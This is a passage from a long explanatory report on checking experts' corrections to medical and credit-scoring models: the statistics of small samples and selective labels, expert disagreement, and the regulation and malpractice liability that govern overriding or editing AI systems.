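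A mistaken objection usually affects one conversation. But if the hospital's software automatically saved every correction the model accepted, it would store the mistaken ones under a physician's name, and the model would read them when it answered questions about other patients. A second physician should therefore review each correction before it goes into the prompt or the training data. The reviewer should see the original case and the reason for the objection, because the model's agreement is weak evidence that the first physician was right.

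## How can one tell whether a correction improved the model?

A second physician can judge whether a correction makes sense, but that doesn't show whether the model gives better answers with it. Comparing the model's overall accuracy before and after the correction is rarely conclusive, because many corrections affect few cases and the records often lack the outcomes that would show which version is better.

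### Too few affected patients

The edit to the pneumonia model's predictions for patients over 100 affected only 28 of 5,000 patients, so even turning 28 wrong answers into right ones would have raised overall accuracy by only 0.56 percentage points. The edit made two answers worse, a loss that Wang and colleagues call negligible. They point out that almost any change to a fitted model will lower its accuracy on its training data. They expect the edited model to do better on new patients, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

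Two changed answers are very weak evidence. If an edit had no effect on long-run accuracy, each changed answer would be equally likely to get better or worse, and both would get worse a quarter of the time. Even if all the changes went in the same direction, at least six answers would have to change to meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

Researchers could also look at how the 28 patients fared. Suppose three of them died, a rate of 10.7%. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from the value at which three or more deaths would be surprising to the value at which three or fewer would be:

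$$P(X \ge 3 \mid n = 28,\, p_{\text{low}}) = 0.025 \qquad P(X \le 3 \mid n = 28,\, p_{\text{high}}) = 0.025$$

This gives a range from about 2% to 28%. A hospital that admits patients whose risk is at least 10% could not use such a result, because these patients could stay at home if their risk were 2% but would urgently need a bed if it were 28%.

To work out how many patients would be enough, suppose the model predicts a death rate of p₀ for the affected group and the true rate is p₁. The number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

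$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 sets the 80% chance. If the model predicts 10%:

| True death rate | Affected patients needed | Total patients, if 28 in every 5,000 are affected | Affected patients in each half of a trial comparing this rate with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 | 4,300 | 60 |
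| 20% | 86 | 15,000 | 200 |
| 15% | 316 | 56,000 | 680 |
| 12% | 1,860 | 330,000 | 3,840 |

A sample of 5,000 is therefore large enough to detect a death rate three times what the model predicts, but not one and a half times. The numbers in the last column are larger because a trial has to estimate two rates instead of comparing one with a fixed number. Corrections to common features are easier to test. If 10% of patients had asthma, 5,000 records would include 500 asthmatics, enough to detect a rise in their death rate from 10% to 15%. But those patients would have received prompt care, so even a large sample would not show how asthmatics do without it.

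### Outcomes missing from the records

Nobody can observe whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid, or how a patient who received intensive care would have fared without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determined which outcomes could be observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering it as a student, when he advised a company that made very small loans. He could check whether borrowers had repaid when an AI would have refused people the loan officers approved, but he had no repayment data for people the officers had refused and the AI would have approved.

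Suppose officers approved 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 380 of the borrowers (5.4%) defaulted. A corrected model would have approved 6,800 of the same borrowers, 340 of whom defaulted, and another 300 people whom the officers refused. Its default rate could lie anywhere between

$$\frac{340}{7{,}100} = 4.8\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{340 + 300}{7{,}100} = 9.0\%$$

The model would have a lower default rate than the officers if no more than 45 of the 300 defaulted. The bank's records can't show whether that is true, and the officers may have refused these people for good reasons that they never wrote down.

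A lender can therefore test a correction that makes its model stricter far more easily than one that makes it more lenient. The rule that removes the job deduction for trainee doctors is lenient, so the bank has never seen the outcomes that would show its benefits.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Some outcomes are missing because of the decision itself. In bail cases, a standard example, a court never learns whether a defendant in jail would have returned for trial. People who make the same kind of decision differ in how strict they are, and these differences reveal some of the missing outcomes. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) use these differences in a method called contraction, which they tried on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*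 (2026) also lists later work on the problem by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018).

To use contraction, a bank could assign applicants at random to two teams of loan officers, 10,000 to each. Suppose the lenient team approves 9,000 and the strict team approves 8,000, of whom 640 default.

1. The bank takes the lenient team's 9,000 loans, for which it knows the outcomes.
2. The corrected model ranks these borrowers by risk, and the bank removes the 1,000 riskiest from the list.
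3. The bank counts the defaults among the remaining 8,000 and compares them with the strict team's 640.

If 500 of the remaining borrowers defaulted, adding the model to the lenient team's decisions gives better results than the strict team at the same approval rate. This doesn't show how the model would do alone, because the lenient team had already refused 1,000 people, perhaps based on information the model didn't have. The comparison also fails if the teams serve different kinds of applicants, such as borrowers in a rich district and a poor one. And if both teams refuse every trainee doctor, contraction can't test the trainee rule.

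Exact answers require strong assumptions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the choice of decision-maker as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects who gets a loan but does not otherwise affect who repays, and concludes that the conditions for an exact answer are too strong. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gets exact answers by assuming that, among applicants with the same recorded facts, approval is unrelated to whether they would repay, and that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. The first assumption is hard to justify here, because an expert's correction is most valuable when the expert knows something the records leave out.

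### A trial in which people still decide

A lender can learn more from a trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, propose giving people AI recommendations in a random selection of cases while letting them make every decision. A bank could use the same design to compare an old model with a corrected one:

| | Officers who see the old model | Officers who see the corrected model |
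|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Approved | 7,000 | 7,300 |
| Defaulted | 380 | 395 |
| Repaid | 6,620 | 6,905 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | R − 6,620 | R − 6,905 |

Nobody knows R, the number of applicants in each group who would repay if they got a loan. But because the bank assigned applicants at random, R should be about the same in both groups, and it cancels out when the bank subtracts one column from the other. Officers who saw the corrected model wrongly refused about 285 fewer people and approved 15 more who defaulted. If refusing a good borrower is ℓ times as bad as a default, the change in total harm is

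$$(395 - 380) - \ell\,(6{,}905 - 6{,}620) = 15 - 285\,\ell$$

The correction helps unless a default is more than 19 times as bad as refusing a good borrower. The bank has to decide how much worse a default is, and D'Amour notes that defaults mostly hurt the lender while wrongful refusals mostly hurt applicants. The difference in defaults could also be due to chance, since with groups of this size its 95% interval runs from about 39 fewer to 69 more.

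The method assumes that an applicant's outcome depends only on whether he or she gets the loan, not on how the officer reached the decision. The officers at the Chinese small-business lender also changed the amount, the interest rate and the term, so comparing approvals alone would have missed part of their effect.

If the corrected model is to decide alone, even this trial gives only a range for its performance. Comparing the model with a single group of officers gives a range whose width is (1 + ℓ) times the share of applicants whom the officers refuse but the model would approve. That share was 3% in the earlier example. D'Amour explains that using both groups gives a narrower range than using only the more lenient one.

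### Obtaining or guessing the missing outcomes

A lender can also observe some of the missing outcomes by risking money on applicants it would otherwise refuse. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* finds that, in a simple case where all applicants look alike, the best policy is to start with a lenient threshold and make it stricter as outcomes accumulate. A bank considering the trainee rule could lend to a random sample of the trainees it would otherwise refuse. About 86 loans would usually be enough to distinguish a default rate of 20% from one of 10%. A hospital could not ethically do the same with asthma patients.

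Another approach uses experts' decisions in place of outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard statistical adjustments often fail even when the records contain everything the experts knew. One reason is that if every loan officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, there are no similar loans from which to estimate the outcome. De-Arteaga and her colleagues propose filling such gaps with the decision the experts consistently agree on.

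*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a later version in simulations modelled on a child maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only if a call screener passes the case on. Combining expert decisions with known outcomes gave the best results except in a set-up the paper identifies as the method's failure mode. In a bank, officers might all agree and be wrong. If they had always refused trainee doctors for having been in the job only a short time, the method would record the trainees as bad risks and reinforce the error the loan officer wanted to correct.

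### How far experts disagree

A hospital could instead ask experts to judge the answers that a correction changed. The result may then depend on whom it asks. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, had 115 American pathologists each read 60 slides and compared their 6,900 diagnoses with those of a panel of three leading specialists. They agreed with the panel 75.3% of the time:

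| Panel's diagnosis | Agreed | Chose something more serious | Chose something less serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no abnormal cells of concern | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer) | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

The panel's members also disagreed with one another. Working independently, they all gave the same diagnosis in only 180 of the 240 cases. The study deliberately included many difficult cases and allowed only one slide for each, so pathologists probably agree more often in ordinary practice. But experts tend to correct a model on difficult cases. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* cites a review in which pathologists mistook up to 3.2% of benign lesions for carcinoma in situ in studies with representative samples,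 and up to 34% in studies of cases sent for a second opinion.

Physicians also disagree about the answers of language models. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time, and two physicians who did so at random at that rate would have disagreed in about 35% of cases. They disagreed slightly more often, in 25.8% of cases, on criteria about emergency referrals, where an error could be especially dangerous.

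Some of this could come from strict and lenient graders. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who study variation in professional judgment, call such a difference level noise. For example, an insurance underwriter might quote 10% more than her colleagues for every policy. Another underwriter might charge average prices overall but quote more than his colleagues for restaurants and less for warehouses, which is pattern noise. A company can correct level noise by adjusting each person's figures, but to correct pattern noise it would have to know each underwriter's habits in detail.

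On HealthBench, differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the case, the physician's reaction to it, or chance. Removing the votes of seven unusual graders reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Giving reviewers the full case might help, although Borgohain and Mariathas find that these problems explain only about 3% of the variation.

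Unreliable grading makes a real improvement look smaller. If a reviewer's yes-or-no judgments are right with probability *r*, and his or her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, then

$$\text{measured gain} = (2r - 1) \times \text{true gain}$$

If a reviewer is right 85% of the time, a gain of 10 points appears as 7, and the hospital needs about twice as many cases to detect it. If the physician who wrote the correction also grades the answers, the grading mistakes are probably related to any mistakes in the correction, so a bad correction can look good. Someone else should therefore grade the answers, without knowing which version of the model gave which one. Reliable outcomes, where they exist, are a better test than any reviewer, since formulas predicted at least as well as experts in most of the studies that Grove and colleagues collected.

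### Combining conflicting corrections

Suppose five physicians agree that the pneumonia model's asthma score of −0.2 is too low, but propose replacing it with 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The new score depends on how the hospital combines their answers:

| Method | New score | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0 | The experts are more often right than wrong, and do not share the same mistakes |
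| Median | 0.2 | An extreme answer is more likely to be a mistake than an insight |
| Average | 0.3 | Errors in opposite directions cancel out |
| More weight for experts with better records | Depends on the records | Success on past cases carries over to this question |
| Discussion until they agree | Whatever they settle on | Good arguments count for more than seniority |
| The smallest change that all five support | 0 | Doing too little is safer than doing too much |
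| A separate score for each clinic | Five scores | The physicians disagree because their patients differ |

Chen and colleagues point out that every such method involves a value judgment, since it may favour one expert over another or leave some underrepresented when it breaks a tie. The choice of method can change many answers. In the breast biopsy study, the panel settled its disagreements by discussion, and in 17 of the 60 disputed cases it reached a different diagnosis from the one participants chose most often. A model corrected to match the panel would look worse if the hospital tested it against the majority.

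Adding more experts helps less than it may seem, because they often learned from the same textbooks and colleagues. If each expert's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ, the average of *k* experts has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five experts' judgments reduces the variance by 40%, and averaging a thousand would reduce it by less than half. If all five physicians overestimate the danger of asthma for the same reason, none of the methods in the table will detect the error.

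When experts disagree because their patients differ, averaging their answers can make the model worse for everyone. One version of RuleEdit had a similar problem when the researchers applied therapists' edits to patients other than the one they were made for. It makes sense to ask why experts disagree before choosing how to combine their answers. A vote is more suitable when they have seen the same evidence and judge it differently.

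### Checking a correction step by step

No single test deals with small samples, missing outcomes and unreliable reviewers, so a hospital or lender has to check a correction in several ways. For a change to the asthma score, the procedure could be:

1. State the reason, and whether it is a claim about outcomes or a choice about which error is worse. Say in advance which patients the edit should affect and, for a claim about outcomes, what result would count against it.

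2. Run both versions on stored cases and list every answer that changes. Wang and colleagues' editing program can use either cases kept out of training or a sample of the training data, but only the former give a fair comparison. The hospital should also compare results by sex, age, ethnicity and related illnesses such as chronic lung disease. If it tests 20 groups at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm.

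3. Run the corrected model silently beside the old one. Both score each new patient, but clinicians see only the old score. This exposes software faults and shows how many decisions would change. If the old process sends home a patient whom the new model would admit, the hospital can also learn how that patient did at home. A physician should review such cases on the same day, because it would be wrong to leave someone in danger for the sake of a test.

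4. Release the new version in stages, starting with a few randomly chosen wards, so that the hospital can compare them with the others. It should decide beforehand what would make it stop. A quiet start is only mildly reassuring, because even if none of the first 60 affected patients comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 5%.

5. Keep a way back, such as the edit history in Wang and colleagues' program. The hospital should also record which version scored each patient. Otherwise, the next training set will mix decisions made under both versions, and nobody will be able to separate them.

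The second step has a limitation that a larger dataset doesn't remove. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Because the sepsis model's label recorded treatment, a correct edit for a group that doctors tended to treat later could look like a mistake. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that adding more information about each patient doesn't always improve a risk score either. Such information could help the sepsis model predict when doctors delay treatment, which would improve its measured accuracy without making it better at recognising sepsis. The hospital could have specialists review a sample of the records and decide which children had sepsis, whether or not anyone had treated them.

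The third and fourth steps are slow when a correction affects few people. A hospital that treats 2,000 pneumonia patients a year would see about 11 affected by an edit as narrow as the one for people over 100. It would need 28 years to collect the 316 patients required to tell a death rate of 15% from one of 10%. Several hospitals could pool their results if they had made the same edit and treated similar patients. Otherwise, the hospital has to decide mainly by how strong the physician's reason is and how much harm each kind of error would do, and it should record that the outcome data were inconclusive.

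## Who may change a model in use, and who is liable?

The law generally lets experts override a model's answer in a single case but sets conditions for changing the model for everyone. A hospital that has checked a correction may still be unable to use it, because the company that sold the model may first need a regulator's permission. A patient can still sue a physician over an override that goes wrong, and in experiments people acting as jurors judged such physicians harshly.

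### When an edit to a medical device needs review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as medical devices. After the FDA clears a device for sale, the manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in the intended use. Filling the dip at 103°F in a sepsis model takes seconds, but it changes which children trigger an alert, so in a cleared product it could well need a new clearance.

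Since 2022, federal law has offered another route, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in an application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without applying again. In its final guidance on such plans for AI devices, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer has to state in advance, in the protocol, what results a new version must achieve.

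Suppose a vendor's plan lets it adjust the temperature curve if the new version is at least as accurate on recent records. A physician's objection to the dip could lead to a new version fairly quickly, while an objection to the blood pressure curve would need a new application. But the accuracy test could also block a correct edit, because the records show which children doctors treated for sepsis, not which ones had it. A vendor that foresees this could include a specialist review of the disputed records in its plan.

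A plan may also cover changes that differ between hospitals, which would suit a correction that holds for only one hospital's patients. But the plan belongs to the manufacturer, so a physician whose hospital bought the model can only report the error and wait for the manufacturer to fix it.

### What a clinician must be able to review

Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians is not a device, so its developer can edit it without asking the FDA. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption, which rules out the X-ray models. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the other conditions. The software must work with medical information, support recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation,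 so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued in final form in January 2026. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. A sepsis alert could be both too urgent and too automated for a clinician to do so.

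This information would help a physician less than the curves of an additive model would. From a plain-language description, she might learn that the developer trained a pneumonia model on hospital inpatients and then suspect that treatment had distorted it, but she would not learn that the model subtracts points for asthma. The condition also concerns only her ability to review a recommendation and gives her no way to change the next one.

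### Reasons a lender must state

American lenders have a stronger legal reason to correct their models, because they must explain refusals to applicants. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a rejected applicant to an adverse action notice with the specific principal reasons. Stating that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

The regulation's official commentary accepts several ways to pick the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cutoff, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. For the hypothetical lender that declined the junior doctor, suppose those averages are the ones in the first row:

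| | Income | Debt | Time in job | Score, with 50 starting points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant who just passes | +10 | −4 | −1 | 55 |
| Junior doctor | +12 | −4 | −15 | 43 |
| Third trainee, original model | +10 | −12 | −15 | 33 |
| Third trainee, after the rule for trainees | +10 | −12 | 0 | 48 |

The doctor falls short only on time in the job, by 14 points, so her notice must give that as the reason. The third trainee's notice would list time in the job first (14 points short) and debt second (8 points short). Once the loan officer's rule applies, the lender still refuses this trainee, but her notice lists only debt, which she can do something about. A correction can therefore help an applicant even when it doesn't change the decision.

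A lender can't replace an embarrassing reason with a more sensible one. The commentary requires the actual reasons, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness, and gives the age of a car as an example. The lender can lawfully either send a notice that looks absurd or change the model.

The pressure is useful when the pattern is an error, as with the trainees, but it is just as strong against patterns that are odd but true. Most of the data scientists who tried GAM Changer thought it plausible that people with almost no debt really are riskier. If they are, a lender that removes this effect to avoid awkward letters makes its predictions worse.

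The requirement to state reasons in a notice also limits how officers can override a score. If an applicant passes the score but an officer refuses the loan, the stated reasons must come from the officer's part of the decision, so an officer who relied on intuition alone has no specific reason to give.

Regulation B lets a lender score an applicant's age only in a system derived from data and validated statistically, and even then the system may not count old age against anyone. An age curve that an expert redrew by hand might no longer meet that standard. A flat rule like "over 26" in the overlay experiment would generally be unlawful for American consumer credit.

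### What bank supervisors expect

A bank also has to consider its supervisors, who relaxed their guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the two other federal banking agencies agreed to, replaced a 2011 document known as SR 11-7. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

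The old guidance, as published by the OCC (2011), directed banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. Under that guidance, frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, were often a sign that the model needed revision. The new guidance has no such passage. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, which had warned about excessive overrides. Banks still have good reason to track how overridden loans turn out.

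Under the new guidance, a model that no longer performs as expected may need an overlay, recalibration or redevelopment. A bank that customises a vendor's model should document, justify and evaluate its changes. If a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment, the bank should compare the model's results with actual outcomes.

The guidance on validation is also looser now. Under the 2011 text, people who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the result were supposed to validate it and any material changes to it. Controls were supposed to let only approved staff alter the code and to record every change. The 2026 text gives more weight to the rigour of the review than to the reviewers' place in the organisation, although those who challenge the model should still be independent enough to stay objective. Under either text, the loan officer could propose the trainee rule,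 but someone else should test it.

The old guidance gave a reason for this that remains sound. Users are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage. Loan officers with targets will report wrongful refusals much more readily than wrongful approvals. If a bank corrected its model only in response to their complaints, the model would become steadily more lenient, even if every complaint were justified.

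The new federal guidance excludes generative AI because the agencies consider it too novel and fast-changing, so the guidance sets no specific standard for corrections that an analyst writes into a language model's prompt. The agencies still expect banks to cover such tools in their own governance.

### Human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an answer, and to stop the system. Organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

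These powers apply to individual answers. An overseer who finds that a model misjudges every trainee doctor can reverse each refusal, but Article 14 doesn't entitle the overseer to have the model corrected.

The high-risk category includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud, so JOEL's analysts would not be covered on that ground. It also includes AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

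When the duties apply, a "substantial modification" will require a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. If a system keeps learning, its provider can avoid a new assessment by describing the expected changes in the original one, as with the FDA's plans. A hospital or bank that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on all the duties of the company that built it, which few hospitals would accept just to change one curve.

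EU data protection law generally restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency had argued that the bank made the decision. After this ruling, a lender can't avoid the restriction just by having a loan officer who nearly always follows the score.

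The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. Under this ruling, the junior doctor could learn that with a year in her post she would have scored 58 instead of 43. She could then point out that trainees never stay a year, a fact missing from the model. If the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator can examine the secret and decide how much the applicant may see.

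### The missed brain bleed

Most of these rules assume that an expert will speak up when a model is wrong. Whether a physician does so may depend on what happens if they object and the model turns out to be right.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in November on simulated malpractice cases. The figures match a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, which *NEJM AI* published on 22 May 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* More than 1,300 laypeople read about two radiologists sued by patients or their families. One had missed a brain bleed and the other a lung abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

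Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% did when the AI had found it. In the lung case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had contradicted a correct AI.

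When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its all-clear results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Measuring a model's errors therefore gives physicians evidence for their defence, as well as helping the hospital find faults.

Liability judgments also depend on when the radiologist reads the scan. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read the brain bleed case, and the AI was always right. When the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when he read it both before and after. The radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times and the patient suffered the same damage, so participants seem to have rewarded evidence of independent judgment. Committing to a diagnosis before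 seeing the AI's result can also protect physicians from being swayed by wrong advice, so this legal incentive is a good one if they have time for two readings. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double reading helps when the AI misses the abnormality.

### Protection for physicians who follow the AI

An earlier experiment separated the effect of contradicting an AI from the effect of giving unusual care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consulted an AI about a drug dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the physician accepted or rejected its advice. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence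 Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in 2023 and 2024 and added participants from Germany, where courts rely on medical experts instead of juries.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
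| US adults, repeat study | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.1 | 5.31 |

(For the German physicians' third rating, the paper prints 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

In 2020, contradicting the AI lowered the physician's score by 1.22 points whichever dose he gave, while giving the unusual dose lowered it by only 0.68. A physician who ignored the AI and gave the standard dose scored lower than one who followed its advice to give five times that dose. In the repeat study, contradicting the AI lowered the score by 0.42 points. The penalty may have shrunk as people learned more about AI, though the two groups of participants could also have differed in other ways. Among German physicians, the difference for the standard dose was not statistically significant.

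Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage physicians from using AI. That is good when the AI is right, but protecting physicians who follow its advice also penalizes those who reject it, including those who had good reasons.

All these studies used short written cases, whereas real jurors would hear experts from both sides and discuss the case with one another. Every case in the studies also began with an injured patient, so the results don't show how often disagreeing with an AI leads to harm.

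### Responsible either way

Following the AI is not a complete defence. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, written from an insurance perspective, argues that the practitioner remains solely responsible for the outcome and that a physician who signs off on a wrong AI result is liable for it. Laypeople seem inclined to agree. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system or regulators.

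In Britain, a patient may have few alternatives to suing the doctor. In *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, Phillips (2026) explains that software alone has not counted as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Medical Protection, which defends doctors, fears that they will become a "liability sink" for systems they neither control nor fully understand.

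So a physician can lose in court by overriding a model or by following it, but the risks are unequal. Suppose the two mistakes would injure the patient equally badly, and every injury led to a trial. As a rough guide, take the brain bleed figures: jurors side with the patient 73% of the time if the physician rejected correct advice, and 50% of the time if he went along with wrong advice. If *q* is the chance that he is right and the model wrong, overriding reduces his risk of losing a case only if

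$$0.73\,(1-q) < 0.50\,q, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > 0.59$$

The patient is better off with the override whenever *q* is above 0.5. A physician who is 55% sure would therefore help the patient by overriding the model, even though accepting its answer would be safer for him. In practice the choice is often more one-sided, because a radiologist who doubts an AI's warning can order another scan, and patients seldom sue over an unnecessary scan. Bernstein told Axios that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine.

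Physicians' fear of being sued over AI may be greater than the actual risk. KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) reports that the head of The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, had seen almost no lawsuits involving AI by June 2026. But a physician who fears a lawsuit may still give in, and there are few court rulings to reassure her.

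In November 2026, the American Medical Association decided to campaign for laws that would protect physicians who reject an AI's recommendation and make vendors liable for defective products, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Complete protection would also cover careless overrides, which the evidence on loan officers and clinicians suggests would be common. A narrower law could protect only physicians who recorded a specific clinical reason when they overrode the AI.

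### How a justified correction goes unmade

Liability discourages changes to the model even more than it discourages overrides. If a physician deletes the asthma score and a patient without asthma then loses a bed to someone who didn't need it, the edit history will show that she made the change. If she leaves the score alone and an asthmatic dies at home, the error will be attributed to a model that the hospital bought and many others use. She is far easier to blame for the first outcome, even if the second is more likely.

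Under the EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, software is a product. Anyone, including a hospital, who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it into service can be liable as its manufacturer. The rule protects patients from reckless changes, but it may well lead a hospital's lawyers to advise leaving a known error in place and complaining to the vendor.

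Vendors may also hesitate to fix a fault because they fear the fix will look like an admission. American federal courts reduce this problem by not accepting a later repair as proof of earlier negligence. But that rule doesn't cover error reports made before the injury, so a vendor with a feedback button may be collecting evidence that it knew about the fault. The safest response to such a report is to act on it or record why not, but a vendor worried about liability might prefer not to offer the button.

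Bizcommunity's article advises physicians to write down why they agreed or disagreed with the software. With a note such as "AI suggests discharge; patient has asthma and needs close monitoring", a physician can show a court that she used her judgment. The note can also help a data scientist correct the model, because it gives the reason for the override, which the override alone does not. This requires the hospital to pass such notes on to someone who can change the model.
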